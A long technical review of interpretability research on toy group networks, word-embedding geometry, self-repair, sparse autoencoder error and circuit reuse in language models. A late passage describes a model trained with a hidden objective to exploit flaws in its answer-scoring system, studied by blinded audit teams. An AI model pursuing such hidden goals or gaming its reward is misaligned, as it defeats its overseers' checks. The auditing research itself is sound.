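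They also made changes whose effects their account predicted. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers a neuron adds should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative sums, cut average loss from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

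Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. In each row of the triangle's table, the trace of the 2×2 matrix is the number of corners in the right place minus one. The same holds for the standard representation of S5 and its five items. A network that counts how many items a candidate puts in the right place will therefore produce scores that look like traces, even if it never multiplies a matrix. Recovering the 4×4 matrix from the neurons doesn't show which account is right either, because a change of coordinates turns 25 yes-or-no answers about items and places into that matrix. Stander and colleagues could not find the lookup tables or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

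### A third account, tested with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The 2×2 matrices of the triangle move its three corners onto one another, and the standard matrices of S5 do the same to five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's weight for a given input can be computed by picking one of these vectors, moving it with the matrix for that input, and measuring how far it points along a fixed direction. The result is a mixture of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and depends only on where the vector lands, as in the coset account. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

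They also described how the neurons combine. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors, which makes 25 for the standard representation, and all of them use the same fixed direction. This explained why networks in the first paper learned S5's second four-dimensional representation much less often than the standard one. The smallest set of vectors for the second representation has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

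To compare the accounts, they turned them into guarantees of accuracy, using the approach that Gross and colleagues had applied to networks that find the largest of four numbers:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealized version. In the third account, the score depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so a single run covers all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
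3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The third account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The coset account's guarantee was 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, which left the neurons' computation as a black box.

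A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because such proofs are very strict. They cast more doubt on the earlier tests when they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction.

The third account is also incomplete. About half of the networks got a guarantee near 0%, and many of these differed from the account in ways the researchers could identify, such as using several fixed directions instead of one. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers had described, so checking for those properties could not show which networks worked differently.

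The matrix account was elegant, general and supported by ablations, but it still needed two revisions. Symmetry correctly predicted the representation, since the group's building blocks do appear in the weights, but it did not predict how the neurons would use them. A network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests, and this problem is worse when one of them is elegant, because researchers have less reason to look for others. Sun and Toneva say that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses it.

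### Learning about a group from a network

In those studies the researchers knew the mathematics and looked for it in the network. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*. They studied the infinite group of symmetries of a floor tiled with equilateral triangles. Three reflections, numbered 1 to 3, generate the whole group, so a string of digits such as 1-2-1 specifies a symmetry. Different strings can specify the same symmetry, as 1-2-1 and 2-1-2 do.

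They trained a one-layer transformer to predict which reflections, written as digits, can come last in a shortest string for a given symmetry. Its attention from the final position showed a pattern of alternating positions, which led them to a rule for when the second-to-last digit can also come last. It can exactly when some digit repeats two places later and the position of its first appearance in that pair and the string's length are both odd or both even. In 1-2-1-3-2, the 1 repeats at positions 1 and 3 and the length is 5, so the 3 can come last, as it does in 2-1-3-2-3, which represents the same symmetry. When they trained the network to predict the possible first digits instead, attention concentrated at the start of the string. They then showed that the first six digits are enough to determine the possible first digits, provided the string is in a standard form.

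They proved both results by hand, and say that experts probably already know them. They didn't extract a circuit, so the study gives no evidence that the group's structure predicts the mechanism. The attention patterns gave useful hints about the task, but the proofs don't depend on having interpreted the network correctly.

### Belief states and board positions

Outside arithmetic, researchers have sometimes predicted a representation without relying on the task's symmetry. In 2024, Adam Shai and others trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is.

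For example, suppose a process has two states, A and B, and stays in the same state 90% of the time. It emits x 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. Starting from even odds, seeing one x raises the probability of A to 80%. Because the process may then switch states, the probability of A falls to 74%, and a second x raises it to about 92%. With three hidden states there are three such probabilities, and because they add up to 1, every possible set of them, called a belief, is a point in a triangle. For one process, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and others found a linear map from the residual stream that reproduced this fractal.

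The theory of optimal prediction gave the researchers the whole pattern before they looked inside the network, so this is one of the better predictions of a representation from a toy task. But the theory would apply equally to a process with no symmetry, and it doesn't specify how the layers update the beliefs.

In Othello, the symmetry was easier to see in hindsight. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the game from the moves so far. Small neural networks could read the board state from the transformer's activations, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda later found that linear probes worked well if they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that changing the activations along the probes' directions changed which moves the transformer predicted.

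In Othello, swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network can treat both players alike if it records each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Researchers could have predicted this representation from the symmetry, but not how the network works out which discs a move flips.

### Circles for days and months

Language models contain a structure that looks much more like modular addition. Joshua Engels and others found that the models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless adds months using its base-10 addition, although it was natural to suppose that it would move around the circle, as the toy network would.

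Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the circles come from the statistics of text. They started with word embeddings, an older type of language model that gives each word one vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two of them (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict.

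Suppose this association is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These invented numbers depend only on the time between two seasons. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have these numbers as their dot products. The vectors lie on a circle, so this shape can arise even when the model is not asked to calculate anything.

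In general, if the association depends only on the time between two months, the vectors must consist of waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the association fades roughly exponentially with time. For many evenly spaced words, this gives the wave with n cycles per year a size proportional to

√(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the yearly wave is 1.9 times as large as the twice-yearly one. The largest waves therefore form a circle, and the smaller ones bend it in further dimensions. Historical years have a beginning and an end, and the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve. For US states, it predicts components that vary slowly across the map. These predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of larger language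 models.

The circle does not depend on months appearing together. When the researchers removed all the statistics on pairs of months, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May because the word has other meanings.) Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and carry enough information about the time of year to place the months.

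The proofs cover only word embeddings, whereas language models also adjust a word's vector to its context. Even so, the theory is the most successful use of symmetry outside arithmetic, because it predicts the shape of a representation in pretrained models. But the symmetry is in the text, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the circle to calculate.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They looked for small sets of directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, by checking whether replacing the activations along those directions changed the model's output as expected. The model combined the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18. At the position where it produces the answer, they could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the model to have used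 the circle to combine the inputs.

To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting activations from the August question into a sum made the model output 14 (or sometimes 114), but never a month. When the model answered the original question incorrectly, as it did for the month twenty months after October, the intervention still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

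About 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, 28 in all, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the total modulo its own period. These are decimal waves, as in GPT-J. A prediction based on the calendar's symmetry would have been right about the representation of months but wrong about the mechanism.

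This conclusion covers one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and that step might use the circle. The model also could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, which suggests it has no general version of the toy algorithm.

### Tasks without a useful symmetry

Many tasks have no symmetry from which to draw a hypothesis. No operation on the names of countries turns the capital of one into the capital of the next, so a model has to store each capital separately. In Casper's second challenge, the rule for the labels used square roots, remainders and thresholds, and shifting x or y changed the label in no regular way. Concepts that form a hierarchy, such as animals and mammals, do produce geometric structure in language models, but Karkada and colleagues say this structure remains unexplained.

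A task can also have symmetries that don't help. In ARC's task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, adding the same amount to every number leaves the answer unchanged, and reordering the list moves the answer correspondingly. The 432-parameter network that ARC could not fully explain does this task by reading the numbers one at a time, so it treats early and late positions differently. ARC found that it keeps a running maximum, which did not come from either symmetry.

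In the sentences about John and Mary, swapping the two names swaps the answer. This suggests that a model will copy a name from the text instead of recalling one, and the circuits do copy it. But GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits for the same symmetric task, so a researcher cannot predict the circuit from the symmetry alone.

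## Phenomena in pretrained language models that small algorithmic networks lack

GPT-2 small, in which researchers first found a circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, has only 144 attention heads, but it already behaves in ways that the modular addition network did not. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues could interpret ablation results directly and test their account on every possible input. What the account left out was mostly noise, and the whole calculation took a single run of the network. An analyst studying a language model should check whether each of these conditions still holds.

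### Look for components that mask an ablation

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose a task with a simple rule. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one name appears twice, and the answer is the other one. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. The circuit they found has 26 heads and works roughly like this:

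1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it. They record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Induction heads do part of this job.
2. At the end of the sentence, a second group of heads reads this record and steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three *name mover* heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

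"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the correct name's logit lead over the other name. Knocking out all three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, should have ruined the model's performance, but the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, copied the name instead.

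In the modular addition network, removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss. A reader who expected the same of a language model would wrongly conclude that the name mover heads hardly matter, because removing them lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

Keeping only the circuit and ablating the rest doesn't expose the problem either. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was only 0.1 away from the full model's lead, while the full 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes left the two close. But when they searched for the worst set to remove, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so even the 26-head circuit is incomplete.

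They guessed that dropout was responsible, since a network that randomly loses parts during training might learn to keep backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and the late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

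Researchers call this self-repair, but the term covers at least three different things, only one of which is a backup component taking over.

In the second kind of self-repair, a later component was already counteracting the one that the analyst removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds 1 to a score and a later component reads the early one's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component lowers the score by only 0.3, because the later one then subtracts nothing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the John and Mary task to two heads of this kind.

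The third comes from rescaling, not from any component. Most language models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores, which the modular addition network did not do. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5 but also shrinks the stream. If the divisor shrinks enough to raise every score by 2%, the result is 9.69, and the measured loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure a rough guide.

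*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured self-repair on ordinary text by removing one head at a time, using a million tokens for many of its models. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

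Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that opposing components, rather than backups, explain the apparent compensation when a component is deleted. They argue that deletion is too crude to show this because it tests only one point. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single detail. In each of four language models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on the other, and measured what other components contributed at each step. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the main neurons fail and then increase, whereas the contribution of a component that simply opposes them should change along a straight line.

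Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a fitted line with a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the component's input weights matched the main neurons' output, so an analyst may be able to spot some of these components before ablation. I think this explains a lot of self-repair, but probably not all of it. Ahmad and colleagues picked components that write words for true and false, and the straight line holds only within the normal range of activations. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit.

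Analysts can check for self-repair in two ways. One is to compare a component's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it, since a large gap is a sign of self-repair. The other is to remove components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first ablates the main heads and then measures how much more each remaining head matters. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduced a lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Its main limitation is that the analyst must already know the main heads.

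In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found less self-repair in larger models on the John and Mary task, although larger models might be expected to have more spare parts. Gupta and colleagues ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models until the heads' direct contribution to the lead had dropped by 0.5, then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

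| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss of lead at the output | None (a gain of about 0.05) | About 0.38 |
| Suppression of the answer before any ablation | About 1.1 | About 0.2 |

The small model normally suppresses the answer strongly, so it can compensate more for an ablation by reducing that suppression. Models from a second family, OPT, showed the same trend. Ablation results may therefore be more trustworthy in the larger model, at least for this task, and the amount of self-repair in a small language model is a poor guide to the amount in a large one.

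### Test the explanation on text it did not come from

Researchers could check all 12,769 possible inputs to modular addition. With a language model, they can only ever study a small and rather unusual sample of inputs. For example, they found the circuit for the John and Mary task using 15 sentence templates.

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where the model would fail. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. The successful prediction supports their account of the circuit, though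 they admit that someone could have found these sentences without it.

However, the circuit doesn't explain what the model does on the new sentences. The heads that steer attention away from "John" now also attend to the second "Mary", which they never did on the templates. The label "backup" also depends on the choice of text. Rushing and Nanda note that on a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact.

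Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how well simplified explanations apply to new kinds of input. They trained a two-layer transformer to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Its second layer finds the bracket to close by matching queries with keys. They simplified the network as an analyst would, keeping only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most on 1,000 training examples. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

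A direction that barely varies on the chosen inputs can still matter on others, and this kind of simplification discards it. Simplification can also lead an analyst to overestimate the original network. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a four-layer transformer that predicts the next character of Java code. The simplification did little harm for most heads, but one that behaves like an induction head was an exception. With that head's keys and queries cut to 16 directions, the network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but only 61% in one of the other programming languages. Both networks are small and were trained from scratch on narrow data, so the problem doesn't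 require a large pretrained model.

An early attempt to scale circuit analysis ran into the same difficulty. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and others at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. They asked only how the model finds the letter that goes with the correct answer once it has worked out that answer.

The basic methods scaled well. Measuring what each component adds to the scores, inspecting attention patterns and patching activations worked much as they do in small models. These methods revealed a small group of heads and MLPs that produce the answer, including heads that attend to the correct letter. Compressing what these heads read and write to far fewer dimensions did not reduce performance on ordinary questions.

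The meaning of the compressed signals was harder to work out. The heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, which could be used to find its letter. But this accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when random labels replaced the usual letters. So in 2023, researchers could find the important components in a large model but could not say exactly what those components compute. The study also did not explain how the model knows which answer is correct.

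### Measure what the explanation leaves out

Deleting the unexplained part of the modular addition network's scores improved its performance, but deleting what a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct makes a language model perform worse. An analyst who generalizes from the small network will therefore be inclined to ignore reconstruction errors that affect the language model's performance.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this leftover part in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They split each activation into three pieces:

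activation = reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error.

The linear error is the part of the autoencoder's reconstruction error that a single matrix, applied to the original activation, can predict, and the nonlinear error is the rest. About half of the total error was linear, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

When the number of active features was held fixed, larger autoencoders had lower reconstruction error, but the nonlinear part of that error stayed roughly constant over a wide range of sizes in the middle layers examined. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove the nonlinear error. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed their target less accurately, and found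 less interpretable features, than those trained on the linear part. The researchers suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error.

Both kinds of error increased the language model's loss in proportion to their size. It is less clear whether they do more harm than other changes of the same size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations with reconstructions hurt a model more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up studies with a fairer comparison, where the random change pointed from one real activation towards another, the difference disappeared.

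Explanations of whole computations leave parts unexplained too. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds its attribution graphs on a replacement model, in which the MLPs are replaced by a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs from a sparse set of features. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the version used for a particular prompt adds the transcoder's error back in, so it keeps the original MLP outputs. Matching those outputs doesn't show how much the features explain, because the added error makes up for whatever they miss.

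A personal blog post, *cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, reports a cross-layer transcoder error of 11.5% for an 18-layer model with 10 million features and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million. It also reports a score of 0.61 for the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features. By that measure, about two fifths of the influence on the answer passes through something unexplained. This is still a clear improvement over using a separate transcoder at each layer, which scored 0.37.

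The explained part can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical task with known ground truth. The transcoder could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers, and the sparsity penalty can encourage this. The blog post presents the shortening of the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3 as an advantage, but some of it could come from the same kind of rewriting. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

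An analyst should therefore report the size of the remainder for the prompts being studied, and check what happens to the model's answers when it is removed.

### Follow the computation beyond one forward pass

The modular addition network reads three tokens and produces its answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. A language model that reasons at length runs one forward pass for every token it writes. It samples each token at random from its predictions, and that token becomes part of its next input. Tools such as calculators and search engines can also insert text that the model didn't produce.

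A model solving a word problem might send 37 × 48 to a calculator, get back 1776, and state the answer. An analyst who traces the last forward pass will find heads that copy "1776" from earlier in the text, much like the name movers. Ablating them will ruin the answer, and the circuit may pass every usual test. Yet the calculator did the multiplication, and the model decided to multiply and chose the numbers many passes earlier.

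Sampling causes another difficulty because a model can reach an answer by different routes on different runs, so a correct explanation of one run may not fit the next. In 2025, Paul Bogdan and others approached this by treating sentences as the units of reasoning. They measured how much a sentence matters by letting the model continue from that point 100 times and comparing the final answers with those it gave when a sentence with a different meaning took its place. Sentences that make a plan or abandon an earlier approach tended to matter most. At that rate, a chain of reasoning with 150 sentences would take 15,000 runs. The method also doesn't explain what the network computed while writing the sentences that matter.

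*Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes the widening gap between what models do and what researchers understand partly to reasoning "that we cannot yet trace". I think this is the most important of the four differences for current systems, since they now do so much of their work over long stretches of text and tool calls. Studying toy networks gives researchers little practice with this kind of reasoning.

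### Addition as a test case

Toy networks ought to be most helpful for understanding addition. The helix in GPT-J and the 28 periodic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B both suggest a fairly tidy mechanism, but other researchers describe what seems to be a much messier process. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and others reported that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an input within a certain range or a result with a particular remainder, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. The answer comes from the combined effect of many neurons rather than from any single neuron or rule.

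In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out the last digit from the last digits of the inputs. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. This explanation did not match the traced paths, which is a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its computation.

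These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 has a period of 10, and a neuron that tracks rough size plays the same role as the straight line in the helix. The accounts do disagree about whether the waves follow one formula, as in the Clock, or whether each neuron has its own pattern and the answer comes from a vote across neurons. These two mechanisms would produce different mistakes, so errors on unusual sums would probably distinguish them better than another plot of the number features.

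Addition partly supports the claim that the same mechanisms occur in large models. Several language models have periodic features, as the toy result suggested. But the toy network does the same calculation at every frequency, whereas the paths Claude uses for addition do different calculations. The Clock is therefore a correct guide to the representation but wrong about some of what the model does with it.

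The claim about methods is better supported, though mostly because addition is a convenient task. Fourier analysis revealed periodic structure in both settings, and patching activations confirmed that the models use it. But researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 (there are only 10,000) and know the right answer to each, and a short sum needs no written reasoning. Two of the four difficulties above therefore barely arise, so success on addition is weak evidence that the same methods will work on tasks where those difficulties do arise.

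The evidence from addition most weakens the claim that large models are about as understandable as small ones. Nanda and colleagues wrote one formula that described nearly everything a modular addition network did. Addition in language models also has a known rule and short inputs, but after several years of work, researchers still disagree about whether to call the process an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. There is no obvious reason to expect behaviours without a known rule to be easier to understand.

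## Find out whether the behaviour has a circuit of its own

Every part of the modular addition network serves addition, so explaining what a part does for addition explains that part fully. A language model may use the same head or neuron for many behaviours, but a circuit study usually looks at one. The study can then misdescribe the head or neuron, and ablating the circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour may damage other behaviours.

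Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handled every task with separate machinery, a complete collection of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If models reuse parts across tasks, each explanation makes the next one easier.

### Copying names and copying colours

Merullo and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 Medium uses the circuit for the John and Mary sentences on a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They traced the circuit for each task backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output with the one it gives on a slightly different prompt and lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. At each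 step they kept the most important 2% of heads.

Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. In each task, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy the answer. Between these, the names task uses three heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while the colours task uses three others that direct them towards the object in the question. The label "name mover", which came from the names task, is too narrow because many of the same heads also copy colours.

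GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues took the four heads that mattered only for names and forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Part of this gain is weak evidence for a shared circuit, because one of the four heads directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers would help in any case. Redirecting only the other three gives better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected if the names circuit is at work. The intervention requires knowing the right answer, so it tests a mechanism but isn't a way to improve the model.

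They had chosen the colours task because its strategy looked similar, so they also examined two less similar tasks. In one, the model completes the year a war ended, which must be later than the year it began. In the other, it names a country's capital.

| Task | Components in its circuit | Attention heads among them | Heads shared with names | Heads shared with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 18 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
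| Capital city | 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Merullo and colleagues report these overlaps as 17% to 25% and treat them as low. But they searched the names and colours tasks only for heads, so the MLPs in the other two circuits could not count as shared. If only heads are counted, the overlap is 33% to 57%. More than half of the heads in the capitals circuit are familiar copying heads, which here attend to the country and promote its capital.

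The overlap also shrank in larger models. The ten most important heads for names and the ten for colours had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads that mattered for names still behaved as copying heads on colours, though they were not among the ten most important there. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same method with different heads.

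### Adding one to the answer

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found reuse in a more abstract mechanism. They gave models sums with answers that were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. All six models they tested answered 7 at least some of the time, and did so more often with more examples. For Gemma-2 9B, they propose that the extra step works like this:

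1. At each example's answer, some heads attend to the preceding equals sign, where the model has already prepared the ordinary sum. They record that the answer differs from it.
2. At the last equals sign, a second group of heads attends to the earlier answers and brings over the instruction to add one.
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with the ordinary sum.

The arrangement resembles an induction head, except that it carries over a function instead of a token, so they call it function induction. To test this, they replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

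For an input x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x, and a third raises the scores of all digits above x. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt that only asks the model to repeat a digit, the combined effect was to add one.

Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also substantially reduced the model's accuracy at adding two, shifting the letter of a multiple-choice answer, shifting a letter along the alphabet, and adding in base 8. The model could still do some of the letter-shifting without those heads, so other parts of the model must contribute.

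Reusing ordinary addition for base 8 leads to mistakes. The sum 13 + 35 is 48 in ordinary arithmetic and 50 in base 8, while 60 + 16 is 76 in both. A model that adds normally and then corrects the result has to detect when a correction is needed. Gemma made a correction in 7% of the sums that needed none, and failed to make the right one in more than 80% of the sums that needed one.

Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism handles every function, since all their tasks end in some kind of shift. Their test also removes only the difference between a head's output on altered and ordinary sums, so it would not reveal anything else the heads do. These heads also don't carry every task from the examples to the question. Earlier researchers had found other heads in Llama 2 7B that do this for simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Those heads sit before layer 20, while the function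 induction heads sit in layers 29 to 31.

### One number in several coordinate systems

Two tasks can also share a representation without storing it in the same directions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with results below 100, as text or as a picture of the text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they searched layer 43 of 48 for 22 directions that control the answer. Swapping the activations along those directions between two problems should swap the answers.

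They then used the directions from one condition in another. Their score measures how well the borrowed directions work, on a scale where random directions score 0% and the condition's own directions score 100%. For example, if swaps succeed 80% of the time with a condition's own directions, 4% with random ones and 44% with borrowed ones, the score is (44 − 4)/(80 − 4), or 53%.

| What changes between the two conditions | Score with borrowed directions | Score after fitting a rotation and one scale |
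|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 77% | 83% |
| Text or image only | 53% | 91% |
| Both | 38% | 81% |

So addition and subtraction mostly use the same directions, while text and images arrange numbers in the same way but along different directions. A researcher who compared only the directions would have underestimated how much text and images share.

The four conditions might look similar only because all of them are about to print the same digits. To check, Juan and colleagues separated out the 9 directions that determine the next digit. The other 13 still carried the full number and matched across conditions. For pairs of answers such as 52 and 57, changing only those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and switched the second in 77.6% of cases. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern.

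This is good evidence for a shared representation of the result, but not for a shared way of calculating it. Layer 43 comes late, and the same arrangement appears when the model only repeats a number from the prompt. The parts that add and the parts that subtract could still be separate.

### Features with a wider job than their label

Sparse features can have the same problem as the name movers. Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 that some of the features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition are also active in texts that are not arithmetic exercises. The same report covers the model with a hidden objective that the blinded audit teams investigated. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in discussions of a fictional study of flaws in the system that scores the model's answers. A researcher going by those texts would label it as a feature about that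 study.

The feature was also active on all 100 short questions that the researchers presented as a chat between a person and the assistant, but on only one of them without the chat format. Anyone who had chosen examples by topic would have missed the feature's role in ordinary conversations. When the researchers suppressed the features related to these flaws, the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem, one of the behaviours the fictional study describes, fell from about 48% to 12%.

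### Evidence for specialized parts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested how specialized circuits are in five models, using six tasks that included addition, the names task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani estimated which 10% of components mattered most. A task's circuit was the set of components that made this top 10% in at least half of the task's examples. They then compared the damage to each task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five.

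When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points with another. Yet for most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. A circuit can therefore pass the common test of comparison with a random set without being specific to its task.

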